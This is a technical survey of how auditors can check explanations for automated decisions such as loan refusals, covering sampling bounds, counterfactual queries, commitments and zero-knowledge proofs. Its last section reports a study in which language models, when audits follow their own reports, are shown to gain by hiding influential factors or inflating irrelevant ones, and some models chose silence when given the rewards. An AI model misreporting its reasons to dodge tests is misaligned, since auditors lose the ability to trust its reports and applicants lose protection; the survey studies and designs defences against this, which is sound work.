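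The lower bound is for the worst case, and the examples used to prove it are rather artificial. In the one-in-a-million example, the auditor has to distinguish a provider with 50% bad explanations from one with about 54%. The explanations in the proof also predict approval for everyone, including the roughly 10% of people whom the model refuses. Those people would notice at once that their explanations were wrong.

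Finding one false statement takes much less data than measuring how common false statements are. With 5,500 people and regions that each cover one in a million people, we would expect about 30 cases where one person falls into another's region ($5500^2/10^6\approx 30$). If the local losses average 10%, the person's decision will contradict the other's explanation in about three of these cases. Such a contradiction proves a statement false only if the provider said that its rules had no exceptions.

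### How small the regions are

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are often extremely small when there are many features. They imagine people spread evenly over three spheres, one inside the other, with a model that refuses those on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. If an explanation of an approval on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a linear classifier, either its local loss is at least 1/6 or its region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. A larger region includes too much of the spheres' curvature for a flat boundary to separate them. With 20 features, a region with a local loss below 1/6 would hold fewer than one person in a billion.

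This example is extreme too. With 20 features, the outer sphere is less than a millionth larger than the middle one, and few real models would treat such similar people differently. For real data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from how explanations of images look and do not measure any regions. They accept that Anchors, which is designed to produce large regions, can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few features. Their conclusion that a group of users can never audit explanations is therefore too strong for a lender with a short application form, though it is more convincing for images.

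A provider that passes such an audit may still mislead people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trust. A lender could send accurate rules about income and omit equally accurate ones about gender, and its loss would still be zero.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that do not depend on the smallest region. The task is to estimate the average decision in each person's region, which for explanations like those of Anchors also gives the local loss. The bounds depend on $\alpha$, the largest number of people we can pick so that none of them lies in another's region. The share of people whose regions hold at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the population is at most $2\lambda\alpha$. With $\alpha=50$, for example, at most 1% of people can have regions that hold at most one in 10,000 people.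 A few tiny regions therefore have little effect on these bounds, whereas the earlier upper bound is calculated as if every region were as small as the smallest.

Up to logarithmic factors, a sample size proportional to $\alpha$ divided by the permitted average squared error is enough. Cases with many small separate regions remain hard because they make $\alpha$ large. Knowing the model does not always help, since the auditor still has to learn how people are distributed within the regions. Bressan and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to linear explanations such as LIME's.

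### When the auditor chooses the queries

An auditor with access to an interface can submit any record she likes. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how much explanations help such an auditor find out whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. A model is sensitive to gender, for example, if there are two records that differ only in gender and get different decisions.

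Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of such records. If 1% of all pairs get different decisions, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works for any type of model.

For a linear model, one truthful counterfactual is enough. Yadav and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest record with a different decision, using ordinary straight-line distance. If the model approves when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive, the shortest route to its boundary runs at a right angle to it, which is the direction of the weights $w$. The closest point $x'$ on the boundary satisfies

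$$x'-x=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and the counterfactual lies just beyond it. A feature therefore changes exactly when its weight is not zero.

Suppose the score is $3\times\text{income}+4\times\text{savings}-12$, in suitable units, and age has a weight of zero. For an applicant with a value of 1 on all three features, the score is −5. The counterfactual raises income by 0.6 and savings by 0.8 and leaves age unchanged. The auditor learns that the model does not use age and that the weights of income and savings are in the ratio 3 to 4.

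Real counterfactuals rarely meet these conditions, because the result requires every feature to vary continuously. Suppose income has a weight of 10, gender has a weight of 1, and an applicant's score is 0.5 too low. The formula would change gender by about 0.005, which is impossible if gender is coded as 0 or 1. The closest real record changes only income, by 0.05, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that gender has no effect. Providers that prefer explanations that change few features create the same problem.

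Because of this geometry, applicants can also check a lender's explanations by pooling their letters. If the lender has one linear model and always reports the closest counterfactual, the changes in all its letters must have the same proportions. A letter that lists €10,000 and two years of work as the required changes would be inconsistent with one that lists €5,000 and three years. This check can detect inconsistent selection, but it would miss a lender that removed gender from every search, because the proportions in its letters would still match.

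Other kinds of explanation help less. For linear models, the least informative anchors add nothing to the decisions themselves, though typical anchors more than halved the number of queries in an experiment on income data. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that a record takes through the tree as its explanation. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

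| Data and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Their auditor reports that the model is sensitive to the feature whenever it appears on a path. This can be wrong, because a tree may split on gender and then make the same decision on both sides. The auditor should also change the feature and see whether the decision changes.

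For more flexible models, even well-chosen queries may not help much. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) proves a lower bound for policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Suppose there are $M$ candidate policies, and for any query all but at most $b$ of them give the same answer. To identify the right one with probability $1-\delta$, the auditor needs

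$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\delta)M-1}{b}$$

queries. The same counting applies to a lender that could have hidden a rule against women in any one of 1,000 narrow groups of applicants. If each query tests one group, finding the rule with 95% probability takes at least 949 queries.

### When the explanations may be false

The one-query result holds only if the explanations are truthful. If a lender's linear model uses gender, the lender can report a slightly more distant counterfactual that changes only income. That change would lead to approval, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that gender has no effect. An auditor also cannot tell from queries alone whether the lender is answering them with a different model from the one it uses for lending, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. Cryptographic proofs such as *ExpProof* (2025) are another option.

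If the decisions are true and only the explanations may be false, the auditor can test an anchor explanation by submitting records drawn from its region and counting how often its rule fails. With about 740 records, she can estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. She doesn't have to wait for people to fall into the region, so she avoids the problem of locality, but she needs a way to generate realistic records there.

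Checking explanations from outside can take more queries than testing the model without them. Measuring the explanations' failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 records, while random testing takes 299 pairs to find a feature that matters for 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

A counterfactual is harder to test. The auditor can easily confirm that it changes the decision, but she also has to check that no closer record would. Yadav and colleagues suggest trying random records closer to the applicant than the reported one. Suppose the model is linear and the reported counterfactual is 25% farther from the applicant than the closest one. About one random record in 19 would reveal this with two features, but only about one in 430,000 would with 20, because then almost none of the space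 within that distance lies beyond the decision boundary.

For a linear model, the auditor can instead start from the false counterfactual. Suppose it changes only income. She knows that the lender refuses the original record and approves the altered one, so she can repeatedly halve the gap between the two incomes. After 20 queries, she has two almost identical records on opposite sides of the boundary. She then changes gender in both, and one of the decisions will flip unless gender's weight is almost zero. This takes 22 queries instead of one, but she doesn't have to trust the explanations.

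The auditor can also have the provider do most of the work and secretly check a sample of it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes an earlier protocol of this kind for measuring a model's accuracy. To measure the error to within $\eta$, the auditor sends an untrusted helper about $1/\eta^2$ cases to label, and checks the helper's honesty with about $1/\eta$ cases whose labels she already has. For a precision of one percentage point, the helper labels roughly 10,000 cases and the auditor needs roughly 100 labelled cases for the check, ignoring constants.

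*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) applies a similar idea to scores that estimate how much each training record influenced a model. The scores should predict what the model would do if the provider trained it on only some of the records. The auditor could retrain the model on random subsets and measure how well the scores predict the results, but would also need to know how well the best possible scores predict them. Suppose a company pays people according to the influence of their data and halves every score to save money. The scores might then have an error of 0.22, which looks acceptable unless the auditor knows that the best possible scores have an error of 0.022.

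Their protocol therefore also estimates the lowest error that any scores could achieve. The auditor sends the provider a list of subsets and random seeds, and the provider returns the trained models along with its scores. She repeats a secret selection of the training runs, and rejects the scores if any run doesn't match or if their error is more than $\epsilon$ above the estimated minimum. She has to train a number of models proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, however many records there are. If she estimated the minimum by herself, the number would be proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, she trains 400 models instead of 8,000, again ignoring constants. But she needs the training data and the software to repeat the runs, so the protocol is more useful to a regulator who can obtain them than to a group of refused applicants.

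## How can a provider prove that it followed its stated procedure?

Outsiders who have only a lender's letters or access to its interface can learn little about how it chose its explanations, so a lender that wants to show it followed its stated procedure has to give them more evidence. It can disclose enough for an auditor to rerun the procedure, or it can supply a cryptographic proof about files it keeps secret.

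### What an auditor can rerun

Hinns and colleagues describe several levels of access, which differ in how much of the explanation specification the provider states and how much the auditor has to estimate.

| Level of access | What the auditor has to estimate | What she can rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Nothing | The whole stated procedure, with identical results |
| Private model | The model | The explanation methods and the ranking, on an imitation of the model |
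| No model seed | Which model the training code produced | The training, which gives similar models but perhaps not the lender's |
| No counterfactual seed | Which search the lender ran | The model exactly, and the search with other seeds |
| No utility seed | The exact ranking | The candidates, but not their exact order |
| Explanations only | Everything | Nothing |

A utility function needs a seed if part of it is random, such as a plausibility score from a neural network that the provider trains from scratch each time.

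A private model may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. The random version of DiCE, like many other methods, needs only the model's outputs. An auditor with the seeds, the training data and a way to query the model could rerun the method exactly without seeing the model's internals. But she would have to trust that her queries reach the model that makes the real decisions.

Without the search seed, the auditor cannot tell which explanation the lender's own run produced. She can still compare how often a sensitive feature appears in the lender's explanations and in her own. This test is weaker if the model seed is also missing, because the lender's model may rely on that feature less than the models she retrained do.

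### Seeds, budgets and settings

Even with an open file, an auditor can't reliably rerun the procedure if the file leaves out a setting that affects the result. Hinns and colleagues ask providers to disclose every parameter, every seed and the computing budget, and to state the budget in evaluations or iterations instead of time. A search that stops after ten seconds might try 5,000 candidates on the lender's server and 1,000 on the auditor's laptop. The auditor could then fail to reproduce an honest explanation, and a dishonest lender could blame any mismatch on the hardware. A limit of 5,000 evaluations stops the search at the same point on both machines. If a time limit is unavoidable, the provider should also report the hardware.

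Disclosing a random seed does not always make results reproducible. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed, which is meant to control which subsets of features the method samples, had no effect in their setting. A provider should therefore run its filed procedure twice, preferably on different machines, and compare the results before relying on them. Methods that involve no randomness avoid this problem. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a system for checking outsourced data anonymisation, uses exact SHAP scores for tree models because anyone with the same data will get the same scores.

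The provider also has to state in the file how it prepared the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that ordinary choices, such as grouping a feature's values into ranges, can change the explanation of the same model. A lender that records age in years and one that records it in ten-year bands may give the same applicant different main reasons for a decision.

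An auditor can use these records to test conformance directly, but the records do not show when the lender chose these settings or which others it tried.

### Fixing the choices in advance

A lender can show that its specification came first by giving a regulator a dated copy before it takes any applications. If it wants to keep the contents secret, it can instead publish a commitment, which is a short string of characters that software computes from the file and a secret random number. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a commitment as binding if the lender cannot change the contents later, and hiding if the string does not reveal them. The random number prevents others from computing the strings for a few likely files and seeing which one matches.

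When an audit begins, the lender gives the auditor the file and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the string. This distinguishes the honest Bob from the careful Bob, whose files were otherwise identical. The careful Bob wrote his rule after seeing Alice's explanations, so he has no commitment from before she applied. He could get around this by lodging several commitments in advance and revealing only the one that suited him. A regulator should therefore accept only one specification at a time for each kind of decision, and record every replacement.

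Seeds need the same treatment, and Hinns and colleagues suggest that policy should restrict them, for example by having providers declare seed sets in advance. Suppose that for some applicants, 40% of seeds lead to an explanation that names marital status. A lender that is free to rerun the search with new seeds has about a 99% chance of finding an explanation that omits marital status within five runs, since $1-0.4^5\approx 0.99$. If the specification assigns a seed to each case number in advance, about 40 out of 100 letters to these applicants will name marital status.

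A commitment limits only what the lender can choose afterwards. Beforehand, the lender could test several rules on last year's applicants, notice that gender comes up often, and commit to a rule that excludes gender. However, it would have to apply that rule to everyone and could not tailor it to Alice. An auditor who opened the file would see the exclusion and could ask whether it suited the purpose.

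### Pooling a declared set of runs

A provider can commit to several seeds instead of one and use them all. For counterfactuals, a lender might run its search with ten declared seeds, rank all the results together and send the top explanation. For attributions, it could average the scores across the seeds.

More runs make the result more reliable. If a feature comes first in 70% of single runs, it will come first in most of five runs 84% of the time, and in most of 25 runs 98% of the time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' larger experiments, explaining 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. That is roughly ten seconds per person, so 25 runs for one refused applicant would take four minutes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that five runs were usually enough to judge the stability of LIME, SHAP and DiCE, although on one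 data set five runs made the features look slightly easier to tell apart than they were. The provider has to fix the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could choose its result by stopping when the average looks good.

A pooled report should also show how much the runs differed, which can depend heavily on the measure used. Hwang and colleagues compared runs on a large credit data set and counted how often they differed by more than a randomised reference level. The share was 0% after rounding when they measured the overall distance between the scores, but between 10% and 65%, depending on the model and the sampling method, when they compared the top three features. Small changes in the scores can reorder features that are nearly tied, so a lender that reported only the spread of the scores would make its ranking look more stable than it was. *XAI-Refine* (2026), a system for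 explaining predictions of brain age, combines the results of several seeds but keeps each seed's output as evidence. An auditor can use such records to check the average and see how many runs support it.

Pooling results over seeds stops a provider from choosing among those seeds, but the provider can still choose the model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 190 pairs of seeds. It measured overlap as the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was about 0.8 for two tree-based models and 0.38 for a basic neural network. When the study averaged the rankings over seeds and compared different types of model, the overlap was only 0.44, about the same as for two lists that share three of their five features.

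### Reporting every reasonable specification

A provider could go further and report the results of every specification it could reasonably have used, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes one common form, the specification curve, in which researchers list all the reasonable ways to analyse their data, plot the results in order of size and show which decisions led to each one. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied multiverse analysis to fairness scores for a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The same model received very different scores depending on how it was evaluated, so a provider reporting only one score could have chosen a favourable one.

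The five counterfactuals for the 30-year-old loan applicant illustrate such a report for explanations. Candidate $e_1$ would make her a man with €3,000 more income, while $e_2$ and $e_3$ would give her a permanent job, more income and a higher age. We can combine four ranking rules with a choice of whether explanations may change gender. The last two rules use an income range of €200,000.

| Ranking rule | Gender may change | Gender may not change |
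|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes, ties broken by number | $e_1$ | $e_2$ |
| Distance, scaled by the candidates' own ranges | $e_3$ | $e_3$ |
| Distance, with ages from 18 to 90 | $e_3$ | $e_3$ |
| Distance, with ages from 18 to 80 | $e_1$ | $e_3$ |

Gender appears in two of the eight results. This share means little by itself, because a lender could lower it by adding more rules that exclude gender. But a regulator who suspects discrimination needs only one of these results to test on the model. A full report therefore makes it harder to hide an explanation that an accepted rule would produce, as long as someone other than the lender chooses the rules in the table.

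Such reports quickly become hard to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyses a study with 960 combinations of decisions and needs six figures to show them all. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), researchers have not agreed on how to summarise and communicate these results. Some fit another model to the results to find out which decisions matter most, but that model, like a surrogate, can give inaccurate answers if it fits poorly. A refused applicant would probably get little from 960 explanations, so this kind of report suits regulators better.

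Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose a much shorter report, which contains only the statements that every good model supports. If $R$ is the set of models whose error is below a chosen limit, and $\phi_i(h,x)$ is the score of feature $i$ in model $h$, then feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h,x)|>|\phi_j(h,x)|\quad\text{for every } h\in R.$$

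Otherwise, the report leaves the two features unranked.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which the first two features matter equally for the input in question. When they average the networks, the second feature scores 4.65 and the first 3.90, which wrongly suggests that the second matters more. Averaging the ranks gives the same order, because four of the five networks agree on it. The fifth, which reverses the order, has the second-lowest error. Under the unanimous rule, neither of these two features ranks above the other, but both rank above the remaining two. Laberge and colleagues prove that a unanimous ranking never contradicts the ranking from either kind of average.

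An auditor can refute a unanimous ranking by finding one model that meets the error limit but gives a different ranking, whereas an average might barely change. A provider can make its ranking look more certain by leaving out such models, but only until someone trains one of them. The provider still chooses the error limit, and a stricter limit leaves fewer models that could contradict the ranking. Like an average, a unanimous ranking describes all the good models together rather than the one in use.

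### A proof about a secret model

All these designs require an auditor to see the lender's files to check the results herself. *ExpProof* removes this requirement for LIME explanations of neural networks and random forests. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An honest lender can always produce a valid proof, and a lender whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of producing one that passes. Here the lender proves, roughly, that it knows a set of model weights that matches its published commitment, and that running LIME on the applicant's record with these weights gives the stated decision and scores.

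The procedure works as follows:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number, $r_p$. The model's architecture is public, and so are LIME's settings, unless the lender commits to them too.
2. An applicant submits her record and a random number of her own, $r_v$.
3. The lender adds the two numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function, whose outputs look random but are the same for anyone who repeats the calculation. It uses these outputs to make the altered copies of her record that LIME needs.
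4. The lender runs the model on her record and all the copies, and fits LIME's linear model to the results.
5. It sends her the decision, the features with the largest coefficients, and a proof that it carried out every step correctly.
6. Her software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The two random numbers stop the lender from rerunning LIME until it likes the result. The lender fixed $r_p$ before it saw $r_v$, and the applicant chose $r_v$ without knowing $r_p$, so neither controls the sum. This only works if the lender can't predict the applicant's number. If her software always sent zero, the lender could choose an $r_p$ that produces the result it wants before committing to it.

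Everyone must also see the same commitment. If the lender could send each applicant a different one, it could use a different model for each applicant.

### How the proof checks LIME

Proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it, so the designers look for steps that are easier to check than to repeat. The main one is fitting the linear model. LIME looks for coefficients $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

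$$P(w,b)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\bigl(f(z_i)-b-w\cdot z_i\bigr)^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|,$$

where the $z_i$ are the $n$ altered copies, $f(z_i)$ is the model's output for a copy, and $\pi_i$ gives more weight to copies that are close to the applicant. The second term, with its strength set by $\alpha$, favours explanations with few features.

The proof does not repeat the search for the minimum. For problems like this one, there is a second function, $D(v)$, which never exceeds the minimum of $P$. The lender supplies values of $v$ for which

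$$P(w,b)-D(v)\le\epsilon.$$

The reported coefficients then come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of $P$.

The experiments use $\epsilon=0.001$, which is a looser tolerance than it looks. Suppose the copies vary independently in each feature with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all have a weight close to 1. Changing one nonzero coefficient by $\delta$, and adjusting the constant to match, then raises $P$ by about $0.02\,\delta^2$, so a coefficient could be off by about 0.22 and still pass. The lender could use this slack to reorder features with similar scores, so an auditor should consider the differences between scores when choosing $\epsilon$.

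Two simplifications produced four versions of LIME. The lender can draw the copies from a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution, and can keep or drop the weights $\pi_i$. All four matched the model's nearby predictions about equally well. Bell-shaped sampling without weights was the best compromise between accuracy and use of computing resources.

A fifth version, BorderLIME, deals with applicants who are far from the decision boundary. If the lender refuses every altered copy of an application, LIME can't show which features affected the decision. BorderLIME moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the closest point where it changed. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as ordinary LIME's.

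### What a proof costs

The tests used three standard data sets, two of them on credit, and small neural networks with two layers of 16 units. On a server with 64 processors, a proof for ordinary LIME with 300 altered copies took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. An applicant could check it on almost any computer. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals would take the server about ten days. BorderLIME was slower, at 4.85 minutes per proof compared with 1.17 for the same version of ordinary LIME.

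The time needed for the proof depends mostly on the size of the model, because the lender has to prove that it ran the model correctly on every copy. The table gives the time in seconds for each part of the proof on one credit data set.

| Layers in the model | Making the copies | Fitting the linear model | Running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 60 | 42 |
| 10 | 24 | 60 | 108 |
| 20 | 25 | 61 | 179 |
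| 40 | 26 | 62 | 319 |

*ExpProof* cites 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 300 runs would take 75 hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes proofs that take less computation but give a weaker guarantee. The guarantee limits the chance that a provider could pass the check with a different model, assuming the models and queries come from specified distributions.

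The heavy computation that proofs require also encourages providers to use fewer copies, which makes explanations worse. *ExpProof* reports that explanations matched the model better on all three data sets when the number of copies rose from 300 to 5,000, but its timings are for 300. A proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the copies it used, even if it used too few for a stable result.

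### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof gives an auditor without access to the model most of what a rerun would. It shows that the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and followed the published version of LIME. It also covers each applicant's letter separately, so no applicant has to collect letters from other people.

The system assumes that the lender trained its model honestly and that someone set LIME's parameters honestly, so the proof doesn't check much of what an auditor might worry about. If a letter lists only the five largest coefficients and gender ranks sixth, the proof will still be valid even though the letter doesn't mention gender. A lender could also have compared several models or settings before it published its commitment.

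Proofs of training address the first assumption. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a provider prove that a boosted-tree model came from running a stated training algorithm on a committed data set, without revealing the model or the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models and prevents a developer from swapping the committed weights or changing the declared architecture or training objective. Combined with a proof of the explanation, a proof of training would rule out a model that the lender had altered by some other means. But the lender still chooses the data, and *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proves claims about how well a model will perform on new data, explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the committed data set.

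Other systems prove different statements. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves that Shapley scores were computed correctly, but the scores are for training records, not input features. They could support payments to people who supply data, but Alice could not use them to learn why the lender refused her. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves a property of the model. The provider commits to a model and a reference data set, and the proof checks whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A regulator with a precise question may prefer this kind of proof because it answers the question without relying on an explanation. For example, a regulator would learn more about discrimination from a proof that changing gender never alters a decision than from correctly computed LIME scores.

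A lender could still train 200 models in private, keep the one whose explanations it prefers, and then prove that it trained that model correctly. A regulator could make this harder by using the method with two random numbers. The lender would first commit to its data and training settings, and only then receive a number from the regulator that helps determine the training seed. This would stop the lender from choosing among seeds, but it could still try different data and settings before committing.

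## Which of a model's reported reasons should an auditor check?

A language model can make a decision and write out its reasons, so a lender that uses one could send applicants those reasons without running LIME or a counterfactual search. An auditor could confirm that the model wrote the reasons by rerunning it or checking a cryptographic proof, but she would have to test the reasons themselves to find out whether they affected the decision. Each test means running the model again, so she will often test only some of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that her method of choosing reasons to test can create an incentive for the model to misreport.

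### Scoring a report

Zhang and colleagues divide the input into factors, such as a candidate's experience or the requirements of a job. The model answers a question and rates how much each factor mattered, from 0 to 1. The auditor then replaces one factor at a time and sees whether the answer changes. If $M(x)$ is the answer to input $x$, and $x^{j\to v}$ is the same input with $v$ in place of factor $j$, the influence of factor $j$ is

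$$\Delta_j=\Pr_v\,[\,M(x^{j\to v})\neq M(x)\,],$$

where $v$ is a random draw from a fixed set of replacements.

In their example, two people apply for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The model's answer is that A is more likely to get the job.

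| Factor | Reported importance | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" does not change the answer, but removing the punctuality requirement changes it to B.

To score a report $p$, the auditor tries $n$ replacements for each factor and records the share $\hat D_j$ that change the answer. The Counterfactual Brier Score is

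$$S(p,\hat D)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\hat D_j)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of factors. The best possible score is 0. If the tests find exactly the influences in the table, the model's report scores $-(0.01+0.49+0.01+0+0.49)=-1$. Zhang and colleagues also use a normalised version, $1+S/m$, which is 0.8 here and 1 for a perfect report.

Suppose the auditor tests every factor. The measured share $\hat D_j$ equals $\Delta_j$ on average and has a variance of $\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)/n$, so

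$$\mathbb{E}\,[(p_j-\hat D_j)^2]=(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

The second term is noise from using few replacements, and the model's report does not affect it. The first term is smallest when $p_j=\Delta_j$, so the truthful report has the best expected score.

### Checks that follow the report

An auditor who can afford to test only $k$ of the $m$ factors might concentrate on those the model calls important. Zhang and colleagues analyse a rule that tests factor $j$ with probability $k\,p_j/\sum_l p_l$. The expected score then becomes

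$$U(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}\left[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right].$$

The model can now avoid the noise term, because the auditor never tests a factor that the model reports as 0. If the model reports 0 for every factor, the auditor runs no tests and the score is 0. No report can score higher than 0, so this one is always among the best responses.

However, a truthful report sometimes scores as well as silence. In the hiring example, every influence is 0 or 1, so there is no noise and both reports score 0. This tie doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a rational model would stay silent here. Silence scores higher when some influences lie between 0 and 1. For example, if a factor has an influence of 0.5 and the auditor tries three replacements, the measured share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A truthful report of 0.5 then loses 0.083 on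 average whenever the auditor tests that factor.

Giving the model a bonus for every reported factor that the auditor tests creates the opposite problem, because it rewards reporting irrelevant factors. With a bonus of 0.25, a model that claims an importance of 0.3 for an irrelevant factor loses 0.09 and gains 0.25 each time the auditor tests it. With a bonus of $B$, any claimed importance between 0 and $\sqrt B$ for an irrelevant factor scores higher than leaving the factor out. Scores that average over the claims a model makes can reward omission again. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* that such scores improve when a model drops its weaker claims, though the agent they tested shortened its list only when they told it to.

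The solution is to set each factor's probability of a test, $\sigma_j$, without looking at the report. Truth then beats any other report by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma_j\,(p_j-\Delta_j)^2,$$

which is positive as long as every factor has some chance of a test. The probabilities do not have to be equal. An auditor who is looking for discrimination can test gender in every case and the other factors only occasionally, and the model still does best by telling the truth about all of them.

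These incentives matter only if someone rewards high scores, for example by training the model on them or by choosing the prompt that scores best. Developers already train on similar tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a single factor into the input, such as the word "secretly", and, if that changes the decision, checks whether the explanation mentions the factor. But even without a reward, an auditor who tests only the reported factors will miss any that the model left out.

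### What a floor of independent checks guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also propose a compromise that still directs most tests to the factors the model reports. The auditor reserves a fraction $\alpha$ of her tests as a floor, which she spreads evenly over all factors, and lets the rest follow the report:

$$\sigma_j(p)=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}.$$

They prove that truth then has a better expected score than complete silence whenever

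$$\alpha>\frac{1}{1+B},\qquad B=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\Delta_j\bigr)\bigl(\sum_j\Delta_j^2\bigr)}{m\sum_j\Delta_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

The $B$ in this formula is unrelated to the bonus. They describe the threshold as small and report that a 10% floor was enough for almost all of their test questions. If every influence is 0 or 1, there is no noise and any floor is enough. But the threshold can be large. Suppose two of five factors each have an influence of 0.5, the others have none, and the auditor tests two factors on average, with three replacements each.

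| Share of tests that ignore the report | Expected score for truth | Expected score for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.167 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.157 | −0.027 |
| 50% | −0.117 | −0.133 |
| 100% | −0.067 | −0.267 |

In this case, the floor has to exceed 45%. A 10% floor would be enough only if the auditor tried at least 23 replacements per factor, which would require more than seven times as much testing.

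The theorem compares truth only with complete silence, so it does not prove that truth is the single best report, and in this example it isn't. With a 50% floor, a model that reports the two influential factors truthfully and claims 0.1 for each of the other three has an expected score of −0.106, slightly better than the −0.117 for a fully truthful report. The false claims draw some tests away from the factors where noise lowers the score. The proof makes truth the single best report only when no test depends on the report. Since both rules use the same number of tests, an auditor who wants that guarantee has little reason to let any test depend on the report.

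### How models responded

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They tried three replacements per factor, for a total of about 70,000 model runs. The table gives the average normalised scores when the models simply answered and rated the factors.

| Benchmark | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.965 |
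| HotpotQA | Questions that require several paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ | Questions that can reveal social bias | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with a list of facts | 0.458 |

These scores are worse than they look. Reporting 0.5 for every factor is never wrong by more than 0.5, so its normalised score is always at least 0.75. On BBQ, the benchmark closest to a discrimination audit, all five models scored below 0.75, so their ratings were less accurate than reporting 0.5 for every factor would have been.

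Zhang and colleagues first tested the incentives by calculating the best report for an imaginary agent that cares only about its score. When the tests followed the report, the agent reported zero influence for 36.9% of factors, all of which did have an influence. Its reports on the other 63.1% were truthful, but probably only because those factors had no influence, since the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1% of factors when it could earn a bonus. It therefore reported zero influence for nearly every factor. Some of those zeros may reflect only how the calculation breaks ties, because a truthful report scores equally well when all the measured influences are 0 or 1. With independent tests, every report was truthful, and with a 10% floor about 98% were. Two other standard scoring rules gave similar results.

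The real models followed the incentives when Zhang and colleagues told them to maximise their reward and listed the expected reward for each possible report. The models overwhelmingly chose silence when the tests depended on the report, and truth when the tests did not. This mainly shows that the models can pick the largest number from a list. When they saw only a description of the rule and had to work out the rewards, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under independent tests. Over repeated rounds with feedback, the models moved in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that they had worked out the best strategy.

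There is little evidence that current models hide reasons to avoid tests unless someone explains how doing so would benefit them. Independent tests are still a sensible precaution, because they require no extra resources and training could unintentionally teach a model to do this.

### Whether the tests are sound

A high score means that a report agrees with the replacement tests, but the auditor still has to decide whether those tests answer her question. Zhang and colleagues test the wording factor in the BBQ questions by reversing the question, for example from who is more likely to get the job to who is less likely. Any competent model will change its answer, so the auditor learns almost nothing from an influence of 1 about why the model preferred Candidate A.
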